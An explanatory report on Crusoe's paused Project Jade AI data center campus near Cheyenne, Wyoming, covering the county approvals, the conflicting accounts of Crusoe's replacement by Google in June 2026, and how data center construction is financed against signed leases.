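# Crusoe's Paused Wyoming Data Center

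## What was planned near Cheyenne, and who was involved?

Project Jade was a plan for a very large AI data center campus on ranch land south of Cheyenne, Wyoming. The data center developer Crusoe and the energy company Tallgrass announced it in July 2025. On 9 June 2026, Crusoe said it had paused work there at its customer's request. The project continued without Crusoe, and the customer turned out to be Google. On 5 November 2026, Google described its plans as a $17 billion investment in the state in a company blog post, *Investing in Wyoming’s infrastructure, energy and workforce* (Walter, 2026). A day later, Crusoe announced that Google had acquired the site.

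An AI data center houses the specialized chips that companies use to train and run AI models. The chips draw electricity day and night and turn nearly all of it into heat, which a cooling system must remove. A campus is a site with several of these buildings, which can share roads, fiber-optic lines, electrical substations and sometimes a power plant. People in the industry describe a campus by its electricity demand more often than by its floor area, because the power available to a site limits how many chips it can run.

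The power demand of the largest data center campuses is measured in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is one billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear plant. The US Department of Energy estimates that one gigawatt can power roughly 750,000 to one million average American homes, according to Inside Climate News' *Wyoming County Approves Construction of What Could Become the Largest Data Center*. By that estimate, the 1.8 GW that Crusoe and Tallgrass first announced could power 1.35 to 1.8 million homes, compared with the roughly 238,000 homes in Wyoming.

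A project of this size usually needs a developer, a customer, a power supplier and a utility. The developer finds the land, obtains the approvals, arranges the power and constructs the buildings, normally for someone else to use. The customer, or tenant, contracts for the capacity, usually under a long lease, and fills the buildings with computing equipment. Few companies can use a gigawatt or more, and the obvious candidates are the hyperscalers, firms such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta that run computing at the largest scale. The power supplier builds and runs power plants, which may stand next to the data center and serve nothing else. The utility runs the local grid under state regulation and is responsible for every household and shop connected to it.

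That last duty is why Wyoming has a large-load tariff, a set of rules under which very large customers pay for the power supply built for them. News Letter Journal, reporting on a different data center in Cheyenne, explained that the tariff lets the local utility serve such customers without help from ratepayers or taxpayers.

### Crusoe, Tallgrass and Black Hills

Denver-based Crusoe started in 2018 as a Bitcoin mining company. Oil wells often bring up natural gas that no pipeline can take away, so operators burn it off. Crusoe put generators and portable computers beside the wells and used the gas to mine Bitcoin. It later stopped mining but kept the idea of putting computers near sources of energy. Jean (2026), in *Huge Cheyenne Data Center Grows To 2.7 Gigawatts*, a Cowboy State Daily report, describes Crusoe's business as finding cheap, underused sources of energy and putting data centers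 next to them.

Crusoe's best-known project is a 1.2 GW campus in Abilene, Texas, for the software company Oracle and for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Abilene was the first site of Stargate, OpenAI's program of giant data centers. According to Power Magazine's *Wyoming Approves Data Center Campus*, it was already operating in January 2026 and was due to be in full service later that year. Crusoe said at the time that it had developed 3.4 GW in total. It had experience with large projects, but even the first stage of Project Jade would have been 50% larger than Abilene. Crusoe also rents out AI chips through its Crusoe Cloud service, which makes it a neocloud as well, but its role at Cheyenne was as developer.

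Tallgrass is a pipeline company, also in Denver, whose backers include the investment firm Blackstone. It has more than 10,000 miles of pipelines and related energy assets across 14 states, including over 3,000 miles of pipeline in Wyoming, carrying natural gas, crude oil, water and carbon dioxide. Jean reports that Raymon Williams, Tallgrass's project director, gave the Laramie County commissioners several reasons for choosing the area: access to gas pipelines, a nearby carbon dioxide pipeline, a railway and interstate highways for moving heavy equipment, a fiber-optic network, workers experienced in large energy projects, and friendly regulation. Tallgrass had invested nearly $1 billion in Wyoming over the previous three years and was now proposing to spend $7 billion on a power plant.

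Black Hills Corp. owns Black Hills Energy, the utility that serves Cheyenne. The July 2025 announcement did not mention the utility, and at the county's hearing in January 2026 Matt Field, Crusoe's chief real estate officer, described the project as "bring your own power". But Black Hills applied that same month for a state certificate to build a substation for the project, and had signed a substation agreement with the customer, according to a June 2026 company statement quoted in Jean (2026), *Partner Pulling Out Doesn’t Slow Huge 2.7GW Cheyenne Project Jade Data Center*. Tallgrass and Black Hills are both still involved. Telecompaper's *Google plans first data centre in Wyoming with carbon capture system* lists them among Google's partners, along with American Electric Power and the developer Related Digital.

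### The announcement of July 2025

On 24 July 2025, Crusoe (2025) announced a partnership with Tallgrass to develop a 1.8 GW campus in southeast Wyoming, designed to grow to 10 GW. Natural gas would power the campus, with renewable sources added as they became available in the region, and Tallgrass's nearby hub could store the carbon dioxide emissions underground. Chase Lochmiller, Crusoe's co-founder and chief executive, presented the campus as part of a race for AI leadership. Wyoming's governor and both of its US senators praised the project.

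The July 2025 announcement did not name a customer or give a cost or opening date. It was unclear whether Crusoe had a tenant that wished to stay anonymous or was still looking for one, and Crusoe had not publicly settled the question when the county voted in January 2026. Crusoe spokesperson Andrew Schmitt would say only that the campus was meant for hyperscale cloud providers and leaders of the AI industry, Inside Climate News reported at the time.

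The 10 GW figure drew much of the attention but deserves the least weight, because it described how far the campus might grow and nobody had permission to build anything close to that size. The January approvals covered a power plant of up to 2.7 GW, the size the companies were by then describing. The plant's site plan marked two zones for future development, but any building there would need further approvals, according to New Project Media's *Crusoe, Tallgrass receive Laramie County, WY approvals*.

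### Three projects under one name

"Project Jade" came to refer to everything planned on the site. Tallgrass officials told Jean in June 2026 that it had always been three connected projects. Tallgrass was developing the gas-fueled power plant, which it now calls the Cheyenne Power Hub. Crusoe was responsible for the data center buildings, which were to be warehouse-like shells. The customer would own the computing equipment inside them.

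The officials had a motive for separating the plant from the data center, since Crusoe had just left and they wanted to show how little its departure changed. But the county's documents from five months earlier also treat the two separately. In them, "Project Jade" means only Crusoe's data center, and Tallgrass's plant has its own name (the "BFC Power and Cheyenne Power Hub Project"), land and site plan.

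The planned investment was split much less evenly than the land. New Project Media reports more than $40 billion for the part Crusoe led and over $7 billion for the power plant, or about $50 billion in total. According to Jean's report of the hearing, Crusoe's investment alone could exceed $50 billion, and Power Magazine attributes a similar figure for the data center campus to Williams. The accounts disagree on whether the $50 billion includes Tallgrass's share. Even on the lowest figures, about 85% of the money was to go into Crusoe's part, which most needed a paying tenant.

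### The site and its buildings

The site is about eight miles south of Cheyenne, west of US Highway 85, in a new 1,375-acre development zone called the Switchgrass Industrial Park. Crusoe's data center was to occupy 600 acres, south of Chalk Bluff Road, and the power plant another 659.

Crusoe planned five data center buildings of up to 800,000 square feet, two support buildings and a set of emergency generators. Construction would run continuously through six phases. According to New Project Media's summary of the filings, the first phase would provide infrastructure for the whole site, including a looped road, stormwater detention ponds and the main utility lines. The first data center would follow in phase two and the fifth in phase six, with the others presumably in between. Crusoe hoped to start construction late in the first quarter of 2026 and to have buildings operating by the fourth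 quarter of 2027. Power Magazine reported an earlier target of mid-2027 for the first building.

The companies expected about 5,000 construction workers at the peak and 400 permanent jobs, but by June 2026 Tallgrass officials were speaking of "more than 100" permanent jobs. The companies also promised new access roads and $2.9 million toward affordable housing in Cheyenne, and said they would house workers in rentals, hotels and RV parks rather than in the temporary settlements that westerners call man camps.

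Water was the most difficult subject locally. The data center would cool its chips with a closed loop that recirculates the same water, so most of the demand would come when the system is first filled. New Project Media puts that first fill at about 2 million gallons. Field compared it to the water use of 20 households, and the commission's chairman, Gunnar Malm, compared it to that of 23. These figures are roughly consistent, since they work out to 87,000 to 100,000 gallons per household, close to what an American family uses in a year. Topping up the loop would take about as much water each year as three households use.

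Accounts of where the water would come from are harder to reconcile. New Project Media reports that Cheyenne's Board of Public Utilities would supply the data center and that on-site wells would serve only the power plant. Jean reports that the loop would draw on deep groundwater, and quotes Williams ruling out public water for "our facility". Williams works for Tallgrass and may have been speaking only of the power plant, which would reduce the conflict between the two accounts.

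### The county's decisions

Laramie County had to decide whether to rezone the land for industry and whether to accept the specific plans for it. The project had political support before either question came up. In August 2025, the county announced that Malm had met the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, Senator Cynthia Lummis and representatives of both companies to discuss the project (Laramie County, 2025).

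The rezoning request went first to Laramie County's planning commission, which makes recommendations on such requests. The commission's agenda, *Planning Commission on 2025-09-11 3:30 PM* (2025), lists a public hearing on changing parts of three survey sections from the county's ordinary land-use zone to a Planned Unit Development, a category that lets a county set rules for one large tract as a whole. The request then went to the elected commissioners on 7 October as item 20 of the county's *Board of County Commissioners on 2025-10-07 3:30 PM* (2025). According to a news summary by WyoFile, they approved it unanimously, which created the industrial park.

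The site plans came up three months later. Laramie County's *Board of County Commissioners on 2026-01-06 3:30 PM* (2026) lists one public hearing on both plans and two required motions, one for Crusoe's buildings and one for Tallgrass's plant. The board again approved both unanimously. (Power Magazine dates the vote to 5 January, but it also says the commissioners voted on a Tuesday, which was the 6th.) The county took less than four months from the planning commission's hearing to the final vote.

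Wyoming Public Media's *Laramie County commission unanimously approves massive AI data center* (2026) gives Malm's reasons. The plant would burn Wyoming gas within the state, while much of Wyoming's mineral wealth leaves to produce power elsewhere. Malm also expected that residents' energy bills would not change and that water use would be small. Malm saw a link to national defense as well, a natural connection in a county with a nuclear missile base, F.E. Warren. At the hearing, the governor's chief of staff, Drew Perkins, similarly relayed a warning from federal officials that the country could lose its lead in AI to China.

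The homeowners' association of Hyndman Homesites, which borders the site, wrote to the commissioners that its members "accept the inevitability of the project" but wanted to deal with problems early. Inside Climate News reports that the letter raised concerns about deep wells, traffic, noise, light, turbine emissions, odors, wastewater ponds and wildlife movement. People worried most about the plan to drill wells beneath the Ogallala aquifer, which supplies drinking water, into a deeper formation. The association's president, Randy Fox, asked whether the state had the data to show that this wouldn't harm the water above. Jonathan Brant, an environmental engineer at the University of Wyoming, told the same outlet that engineers need to study how aquifers connect before they tap one, because pumping poor-quality water can affect a drinkable supply linked to it.

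After the January vote, the companies still had to answer outstanding comments from public agencies, record easements and secure final regulatory approvals before building. Malm expected work to start within 60 to 90 days, which would have meant March or early April 2026. According to 杨, in *报道：Google疑虑致Crusoe被迫退出，怀俄明州AI数据中心项目并未终止*, a Chinese-language account of Bloomberg's reporting from June, Crusoe completed some early site preparation, and a Crusoe subsidiary held the rights to that work and to the local approvals. Anyone else who wanted to put up the five buildings would have to reach an agreement with Crusoe or return to the county for approval.

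## Was the project paused, or was Crusoe replaced?

Google was replacing Crusoe, and most of the project carried on. Crusoe said on 9 June 2026 that it had "paused", meaning its own work, but some readers thought the whole campus was on hold. Over the next three days, Black Hills, Tallgrass and several anonymous sources gave accounts that sound contradictory but are mostly compatible. The main exception is when Crusoe left, on which they differ by months.

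### 9 June: Crusoe announces a pause

In a press release that Tuesday, Crusoe (2026) announced contracts for 4.9 GW of AI capacity, including capacity for its own cloud service, and a total pipeline of more than 40 GW. It listed five campuses under contract to hyperscale customers: two in Abilene, two elsewhere in Texas and one in Missouri. Wyoming does not appear in the release on Crusoe's website.

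Bloomberg made the pause public in *Crusoe Touts 5 Gigawatts of Data Centers, Pauses Wyoming Site* (Bass, 2026), which quoted a company statement about the Cheyenne campus: "At the request of our customer, Crusoe has paused its development activities". Crusoe declined to name the customer and gave no date for the pause or reason for the request.

Crusoe's statement covered only "its" activities, which did not include the power plant or the substation. Bloomberg's headline was broader and described Crusoe as pausing the "Wyoming site". Broader still was *如出一辙！又一则“数据中心停工”消息引爆美国AI股新一轮调整？*, a report by 龙 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, which described a halt to the whole 1.8 GW project. Shares in Bloom Energy, which makes the fuel cells planned for the campus, fell more than 9% on 10 June.

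Crusoe's own figures gave some reason to doubt that the customer had signed anything. The company was advertising 4.9 GW of contracted capacity, which left out the Wyoming campus. Including it would have raised the total to 6.7 GW. Crusoe could have excluded a signed project because of the pause, but two days later its spokesperson confirmed that no signed agreement existed.

### 10 June: Black Hills and Tallgrass respond

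Bloomberg Law posted Bass's article at 2:30 p.m. UTC on Tuesday. Black Hills responded about 22 hours later, before the New York stock market opened on Wednesday. Black Hills Corp. (2026) told investors that Crusoe was "no longer the development partner" and that the utility was now working directly with the customer. Linn Evans, the utility's chief executive, said the project had "not been paused". Black Hills expected to begin supplying power in early 2028.

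Black Hills' statement about Crusoe deserves more weight than its statement about a 2028 opening. The opening date was a forecast, and the company attached the usual legal caution that its forecasts might prove wrong. Whether Crusoe was still the partner was a present fact, and a listed company was telling its shareholders about it on the record.

Black Hills also said that the project was progressing "as planned", but this was true only of the latest plan, which had moved first service back by about a year. In February 2026 the utility's management had expected first service in the first quarter of 2027, according to Measured AI, a research publisher that reconstructed the handover from public records in August.

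Tallgrass officials spoke to Cowboy State Daily the same morning on condition that they not be named. They told Jean that Crusoe had already left, that work had never stopped, and that Tallgrass was dealing directly with the same data center client as before. They also said they had learned of Crusoe's statement from Bloomberg. If so, the two companies that had launched the project together were no longer coordinating their announcements about it. Crusoe did not respond to Jean's questions.

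Tallgrass and Black Hills both had reasons to sound reassuring. Measured AI found that Tallgrass was hoping to start raising money for its power plant in September. Black Hills stood to gain a customer whose demand would be roughly four times the highest its Wyoming electric system had ever recorded. But physical evidence also supports them. Measured AI reports that construction of the substation began on 10 June, the day of Black Hills' statement, and that work on the pipeline connection for the power plant had started on 2 March.

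### 11 June: Bloomberg reports that Crusoe is on its way out

Bloomberg's second article, *Crusoe Pushed Aside at Wyoming AI Project After Google Concerns* (Torrence, Lim and colleagues, 2026), explained the change by relying mostly on people who spoke anonymously because the information was private. They said Crusoe was under pressure to leave after failing to lock in customers including Google. Some said Google had raised concerns about the cost and timetable. Two said Google was now working to finalize a deal with the remaining partners.

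Another anonymous source, whom Bloomberg described as familiar with Crusoe's business, was more favorable to the company. This person said Crusoe was still in talks to remain involved, had been in touch with a prospective customer as recently as Monday, 8 June, and had presented a budget within that customer's range. Even this source thought it more likely that other companies would buy out Crusoe's interest.

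Very little of the article's account of Wyoming was on the record. Google declined to comment, as did Blackstone, which backs Tallgrass, and Black Hills did not answer Bloomberg's requests. Crusoe's spokesperson said the company had entered exclusive talks with a potential customer but had no signed agreement. The spokesperson also said Crusoe had stopped work at the site but still held the local approvals.

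The spokesperson therefore confirmed an important part of the anonymous account, that Crusoe had no signed customer. Nobody at Crusoe confirmed that the potential customer was Google, that anyone was forcing the company out, or that cost and timing were the reasons.

### 12 June: two accounts become one

By Friday, some coverage had combined Crusoe's statement with Bloomberg's reporting. One example is Collins's TechRadar report, *Crusoe claimed it “paused” a plan to build a Wyoming data center*. The rest of its headline attributed the pause to Crusoe having "failed to win customers including Google".

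Crusoe said it paused the project at a customer's request, but it never said it had failed to win customers. That claim came from Bloomberg's unnamed sources two days later. Combining the two accounts makes it sound as if Crusoe admitted the failure. It also creates an apparent contradiction, because a developer with no customers cannot stop work at a customer's request. The two accounts are consistent only because Crusoe was using "customer" for a company that had not yet signed, a detail the short version omits.

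Two other changes in the retelling made anonymous claims look better sourced than they were. Bloomberg's source, a person familiar with Crusoe's business, became "a Crusoe employee", although Bloomberg had not said where the person worked. Collins also presented the likely buyout as following from the spokesperson's remark about local approvals, but in Bloomberg's article it was the anonymous person's prediction.

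Crusoe said it had paused its own work at a customer's request. Unnamed people told Bloomberg that Crusoe was under pressure to leave after it failed to sign Google and others.

### What the companies meant by "customer"

Crusoe referred to "our customer" on 9 June and to a "potential customer" by 11 June. The later phrase is more accurate, because most readers would take "our customer" to mean there was a contract, and the talks had never produced one. In "exclusive" talks, at least one side has usually agreed not to negotiate with anyone else for a time, which is a real commitment but much weaker than a lease. Bloomberg did not report which side had agreed to this or whether the agreement was still in force in June.

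Black Hills was also inconsistent, calling the same company "the hyperscaler customer", "the potential large-load customer" and "the prospective customer" in a single press release. But here the different labels make sense, because the company was already paying for preparations but had not yet signed the main agreements with Black Hills for supplying the campus with power. It had signed the substation agreement and, in April, another for ordering generating equipment with long delivery times. Under the April agreement it had paid more than $200 million toward that equipment, though the payments were refundable.

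Black Hills kept using this wording for months. In Black Hills Corp.'s *Q2 2026 Black Hills Corporation Earnings Conference Call* (2026), held on 6 August, executives still called the company a "prospective customer" and hoped to complete the agreements by the end of the quarter. Measured AI quotes a request filed with Wyoming's utility regulator on 5 August, in which Google said it was "considering" a data center in Cheyenne. Yet Google had already filed plans with the county on 30 June that named it as the project's developer and owner. Large companies often avoid calling a deal done until they have signed every part of it, so the word "potential" is weak evidence that the customer was undecided about the site.

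By early June, the customer had signed agreements with the utility and advanced a large sum for equipment, but it had signed nothing with Crusoe. It was evidently serious about Cheyenne, though it had not committed to having Crusoe develop the data center.

This assumes that Crusoe and Black Hills were talking about the same company, which is very likely. Tallgrass officials told Jean that the client had not changed. Evans told analysts in August that Black Hills had made a point of negotiating with the hyperscale company itself "from essentially day one". Bloomberg's sources named Google, and its name later appeared in the project's plans of 30 June. But nobody said on the record in June that Google was the customer that had asked Crusoe to stop.

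### When did Crusoe leave?

The Tallgrass officials told Jean that Crusoe left "roughly two months" before they spoke, which would be around 10 April, but Jean also reports them as saying it left early in the year. The two dates are just about compatible if early April counts as early in the year. Crusoe cannot have left before 6 January, when its representative Matt Field was presenting the project to the county commissioners.

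According to Bloomberg's sources, Crusoe had not left as of June. Bloomberg reported that the company "is being pressured" to leave, and the person familiar with Crusoe's business said the latest contact with a prospective customer had been only three days earlier.

Public records offer some support for a change in the spring. Black Hills and the customer signed their equipment agreement on 22 April, according to Measured AI. On 14 May, Laramie County's planning director told a hearing that "we met with Google last week", so Google was dealing with the county directly by early May. A week after the hearing, the county disclosed that it had a confidentiality agreement only with Crusoe, which helps explain why an official could name Google when the companies would not.

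None of this proves that Crusoe had gone. A future tenant may well want to meet local officials while its developer is still in place. The April agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Evans said the utility had dealt with the end user from the start, so direct talks between Google and Black Hills were normal for this project.

Other records point to June. Measured AI found that the stormwater permit for the data center site, which the construction company DPR held, ended on Monday 8 June without a replacement. Bloomberg's source said Crusoe was still in touch with a prospective customer that day, and Crusoe announced its pause the next day. Builders need this kind of permit, which is meant to control runoff, while they are disturbing the ground, so a company that expected to resume work soon would have had a reason to keep it.

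Each side's version also suited its interests. If Crusoe had left months earlier, Tallgrass could argue that the departure had not delayed the project. Crusoe benefited from appearing to be involved because it still owned the local approvals and might have to negotiate a price for them.

The two sides were most likely dating different events. Crusoe's day-to-day role may have ended in the spring, when the customer asked it to stop, while talks about its stake and a possible return continued into June. The phrase "has paused" in Crusoe's statement could refer to a decision made weeks earlier. Crusoe may have disclosed the pause only when it published its contract total and had to explain why the Wyoming campus was missing from it. This is an inference, since no public document dates the customer's request.

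Crusoe's departure continued in stages after June. Measured AI quotes a county memorandum of 8 July stating that Crusoe "has withdrawn from the project", but the company kept an interest until the sale to Google that it announced in November. The confusion also persisted. On the August call, Scotiabank analyst Andrew Weisel was still asking Black Hills about the "big change in June", and Evans replied that Crusoe's exit had caused no delay.

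### Which explanation fits best?

A pause of the whole project is the easiest possibility to rule out. The utility denied it on the record, Tallgrass denied it on background, and construction of the substation and pipeline connection went ahead.

Tallgrass's claim that work never stopped is harder to accept for the data center itself. Crusoe had halted its site preparation, and the stormwater permit had ended. Google then submitted a new plan on 30 June with four data center buildings instead of five. Tallgrass and Black Hills were responsible for power, so they were best placed to describe that work. Work on the data center land probably stopped for a while as the project changed developers.

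Crusoe's statement was therefore literally true, and it does not conflict with Black Hills' denial, because Crusoe said it had stopped its own work and Black Hills said the project had continued. Even the word "paused" is defensible, since Crusoe was apparently still negotiating to stay and could not be certain it was finished. But the statement gave readers the wrong impression. "Paused" suggests that work will probably resume, and even the source closest to Crusoe thought a buyout more likely. "Our customer" suggests a signed contract that did not exist. Crusoe also left out the most important fact for anyone following the campus, that its partners were going ahead without it.

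Crusoe said it stopped because the customer asked it to, and Bloomberg's source described Crusoe as still wanting to stay. Both accounts count against the possibility that Crusoe chose to leave, although Cowboy State Daily's headline described it as "pulling out" and the county's word "withdrawn" could mean the same thing.

The evidence best fits a customer replacing its developer, and much of it is on the record. Crusoe acknowledged that it had stopped at a customer's request and had no signed agreement. Black Hills said that Crusoe was out and that the utility was dealing directly with the customer. Three weeks later, Google named itself as the developer. The accounts of pressure on Crusoe and the reasons for it come from anonymous sources and are less certain. Between 9 and 12 June, the replacement was still incomplete because Google had not finalized its deal and Crusoe still held the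 approvals.

In its November announcement, Crusoe said the sale marked the completion of its "pre-development work", meaning site selection, government approvals and power strategy. That reasonably describes what it achieved at Cheyenne, but in January the company still planned to build the data center itself.

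## Why does a data center developer need a signed customer?

A developer borrows most of the cost of building a data center, and lenders expect to be repaid from the customer's rent. Crusoe could not have paid for Project Jade on its own. Its part of the campus was to cost more than $40 billion, while investors valued the company at $10 billion in 2025, as Torrence and colleagues report. A signed lease would have given Crusoe future rent to borrow against.

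### From land to rent

A developer first secures land, often through an option, which is a right to buy later at an agreed price. If the project fails, the developer loses the option fee rather than the price of the land. Next, the developer pays engineers and lawyers to design the site and win approvals. The developer bears all the risk of this spending, but it is small compared with the cost of the buildings. Approvals can also keep some value after a project fails, because another company may want to buy them.

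The developer next needs power, which costs far more. White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds* describes two ways to get it. The developer can fund extra generation for the local grid through an agreement with a utility, or contract with a company that builds a plant for the data center alone. Either way, someone has to order equipment years before any tenant pays rent. At Cheyenne, Tallgrass and the customer were mainly responsible for that, so Crusoe carried less of this risk than many developers do.

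When the customer signs a lease, it promises to pay rent for a fixed term, often 10 to 15 years, provided the developer delivers a suitable building by an agreed date. The customer may pay little at signing, but it takes over the risk of an empty building from the developer. The developer still bears the risk of finishing late or over budget.

Once a customer signs a lease, the developer can arrange a construction loan. The borrower is usually a separate company that owns only the project. Lenders take a claim on the buildings and the rent, and they normally have little or no claim on the developer's other assets. The owners also invest their own cash, which absorbs the first losses. Banks commonly split the largest loans. For example, 11 lenders shared a $6.92 billion loan to the data center company QTS (S&P Global, 2026).

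The most money is at risk near the end of construction, when the owners and lenders have spent billions and collected no rent. Once the customer moves in, the rent covers running costs first, then the loan payments, and the owners keep the rest. The owners usually then replace the construction loan with longer-term debt, so the lease has to satisfy a second set of lenders.

### Why the customer's credit matters most

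If a developer goes bankrupt, its lenders can take over the building and keep collecting rent, but if the customer stops paying, they must find another company that wants an expensive, specialized building. Lenders therefore care most about the length of the lease and the customer's credit rating, which is an agency's assessment of how likely a company is to pay its debts.

Developers tend to borrow at lower interest rates when they have a strong signed customer. In June 2026, Cipher Digital was selling $810 million of junk bonds, which are rated below investment grade, to build a Texas data center that Amazon had leased for 15 years. The bonds yielded only 6.25%, according to *Cipher Digital raises $810 million in junk bonds* (Stanciuc, 2026). *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares loans for AI equipment. The neocloud CoreWeave paid between 7% and 15%,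 with the 7% loan backed by a contract with Meta. The developer Fermi, whose Project Matador campus had only a non-binding letter of intent, paid 12.3% to 16.9%. These rates don't carry over directly to a construction loan, because equipment loses value faster than buildings do. But the range in CoreWeave's rates is still useful evidence, because the borrower is the same throughout.

Each year of rent pays off part of the debt, so a longer lease repays more of it. If the lease ends before the debt is repaid, the lender depends on the customer renewing or on another tenant wanting a building designed for chips that are by then 10 or 15 years old.

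Even a large customer can support only a limited amount of borrowing. The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks* describes major banks reaching their internal risk limits. Its main example is a $38 billion loan package for Oracle data centers in Texas and Wisconsin (the Texas site is not Crusoe's Abilene campus). Banks normally sell pieces of such loans to other investors, but many of those investors could not take on more exposure to Oracle, according to eMarketer's *AI data centers prove a catch-22 for banks*. On another Oracle project, banks pulled back and the bond investor PIMCO anchored $10 billion of the financing, as The Next Web's *Oracle needed the world's biggest bond fund* reports. Crusoe had sounded out Oracle about Wyoming before it talked to Google, but an Oracle lease there might have been harder to borrow against than the one Crusoe already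 had in Abilene.

### How Crusoe financed Abilene

In October 2024, Crusoe (2024) announced a $3.4 billion joint venture to fund the first two buildings at Abilene, with 206 MW of capacity. Its partners were Blue Owl Capital, a large investment manager, and Primary Digital Infrastructure, which advises on and invests in data centers. The project was already "100% long-term leased" to a single tenant, which Crusoe described only as a Fortune 100 hyperscale company. Commercial Observer's *JP Morgan Chase Supplies $2.3B for Texas Data Center Project* (2025) identified the tenant as Oracle.

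The partners called the deal a "forward takeout", in which investors commit to fund or buy a project before it is finished. This frees the developer's money for its next project. Crusoe would still design, build and operate the data center. JPMorgan Chase then arranged a $2.3 billion construction loan that covered about two-thirds of the venture's cost.

The second phase followed the same pattern on a larger scale. In May 2025, Crusoe and the same partners announced funding for six more buildings, which brought the campus to 1.2 GW and the joint venture to $15 billion (Crusoe, 2025). A group of lenders led by JPMorgan provided $7.1 billion, according to Commercial Observer's *JP Morgan Chase Lends $7B on Oracle-Leased Texas Data Center Development* (2025). Bisnow puts the second phase at $11.6 billion of debt and equity, so the owners' share was about $4.5 billion.

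Across both phases, the total is $9.4 billion of loans and $5.6 billion of the owners' money, or 63% debt. DBTA's *Oracle Makes $40B Deal with NVIDIA for AI Data Center in Texas* relays slightly different figures from the Financial Times, with $9.6 billion in the two loans and around $5 billion in cash from Crusoe and Blue Owl. Neither account separates Crusoe's cash from its partners', but Crusoe's chief executive said in the May announcement that a project of this size "would simply not be possible" without those partners.

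DBTA reports that Oracle's lease runs for 15 years and that Oracle planned to spend about $40 billion on Nvidia chips for the site. Oracle would then provide the computing power to OpenAI. This arrangement matters to the lenders because Oracle owes the rent whether or not OpenAI pays. A tenant that has put $40 billion of chips into $15 billion of buildings also has a strong reason to keep paying rent, at least until the chips are out of date.

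Abilene departed slightly from the textbook order because construction began before the financing arrived. Work on the first phase started in June 2024, about seven months before JPMorgan's loan, and work on the second started in March 2025, two months before the $7.1 billion. The owners must have paid for the early work some other way, probably with their own cash. That is a reasonable risk for a developer that has a tenant or is close to signing one. Crusoe had also started preparing the site at Cheyenne, but its customer there never signed.

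### A worked example: one 300 MW building

The figures below are illustrative and do not describe a real building. The example has 300 MW of power for computing equipment, a little less than each of Crusoe's five Cheyenne buildings would have had if they had shared 1.8 GW equally. It assumes that:

- Construction costs $12 million per megawatt, or $3.6 billion. The Bitcoin miner Cipher Mining expected to pay $9 million to $11 million per megawatt at a Texas site, according to Blockworks' *Cipher Mining inks $3B AI hosting deal with Fluidstack*. Abilene works out at $12.5 million, including some on-site power generation.
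- The owners borrow two-thirds of the cost, $2.4 billion, and put in $1.2 billion themselves.
- The loan carries 6.25% interest, the yield on Cipher Digital's bonds, and equal yearly payments clear it over a 15-year lease.
- Running costs take 20% of the rent. Cipher Mining expected 15% to 20%.
- Lenders want the income left after running costs to be 1.3 times the loan payment, as a cushion.

The yearly payment on a loan of size L, at interest rate r over n years, is L × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n), which is $251 million here. Rent of $314 million a year would just cover the payment and the running costs, and the lenders' cushion raises the rent needed to $408 million.

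The owners would want more than $408 million a year in rent, which would leave them about $75 million a year on the $1.2 billion they invested, a return of roughly 6%. Cipher Mining's lease brings in about $1.8 million per megawatt a year. At that rate, this building would bring in $536 million a year, and the owners' return would rise to about 15%. The table keeps the rent at $408 million to show how quickly the lenders' cushion can disappear.

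| Case | Loan | Owners' cash | Yearly loan payment | Income ÷ payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time and on budget | $2.40bn | $1.20bn | $251m | 1.30 |
| Six months late, interest added to the loan | $2.48bn | $1.20bn | $259m | 1.26 |
| 15% over budget, owners pay | $2.40bn | $1.74bn | $251m | 1.30 |
| 15% over budget, lenders pay | $2.94bn | $1.20bn | $308m | 1.06 |
| 10-year lease instead of 15 | $2.40bn | $1.20bn | $330m | 0.99 |
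| No tenant | $2.40bn | $1.20bn | $251m | 0 |

A six-month delay adds a manageable $75 million in interest, but the lease poses a greater danger. The first $204 million of rent arrives half a year late, and if the lease has a fixed end date, the owners never recover it. Leases may also let the customer claim damages for a late building, or cancel if the delay is long enough.

A 15% overrun costs $540 million. Lenders usually commit a fixed sum and expect the owners to cover the rest, so this overrun would increase the cash the owners must supply by 45%. In some build-to-suit leases, the rent depends on the construction cost, so the customer bears much of the overrun. Under such a lease, this overrun would add about $61 million a year to the rent, so a customer negotiating one would care a great deal about the developer's budget. Bloomberg's sources said Google was worried about cost and timetable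 in Wyoming, but the terms under discussion are not public.

Without a tenant, the owners owe $251 million a year in loan payments and have no rent to cover them. A 1.8 GW campus would need six buildings this size, with loan payments of about $1.5 billion a year. Lenders are unlikely to take that risk on a company of Crusoe's size without a signed customer.

### What exclusive talks are worth

Exclusive talks let a potential customer examine a site's budget, schedule and power plan, often with some assurance that the developer won't lease the capacity to a rival in the meantime. If the customer walks away, it loses little beyond its own expenses and any nonrefundable deposits.

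Talks with a possible customer give the developer a serious prospect and a reason to keep spending on the site. The developer can also mention them when selling shares to raise money. Crusoe apparently did this in August 2025, while seeking funds at a $10 billion valuation. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Crusoe had already agreed a deal with Google for its Goodnight campus near Amarillo, Texas, and was telling investors that Google was considering a similar one in Wyoming. Investors buying shares may pay for that possibility, but a bank making a construction loan needs the rent from a signed customer.

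A binding lease commits the customer long before there is a building to use. At the end of June, Google's parent company had committed to $85.2 billion of future payments on leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centers (Alphabet, 2026). The leases start between 2026 and 2031 and have non-cancelable terms of up to 26 years. Developers can borrow against commitments like these. The customer gives up the freedom to back out, but it gets a delivery date and a claim on the developer if the building is late.

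Crusoe therefore had more at risk in the Wyoming talks than its prospective customer, because it had spent money on the site. Without a lease, its only real protection was the local approvals it held.

### The neocloud lease discussed for Wyoming

Google might have backed the campus without becoming its tenant. Bloomberg, citing one anonymous source, reported that the parties had discussed leasing the capacity to a Google-backed neocloud, which would have helped Google avoid straining its balance sheet. Bloomberg did not name the neocloud or report how far the idea got. The idea is plausible because Google was doing the same thing elsewhere.

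In this arrangement, the neocloud signs the lease and owes the rent. Google provides a backstop, which is a promise to pay some or all of the rent if the neocloud defaults. Lenders can then rely on Google's credit, even if the tenant is a young company with a weak credit rating or none.

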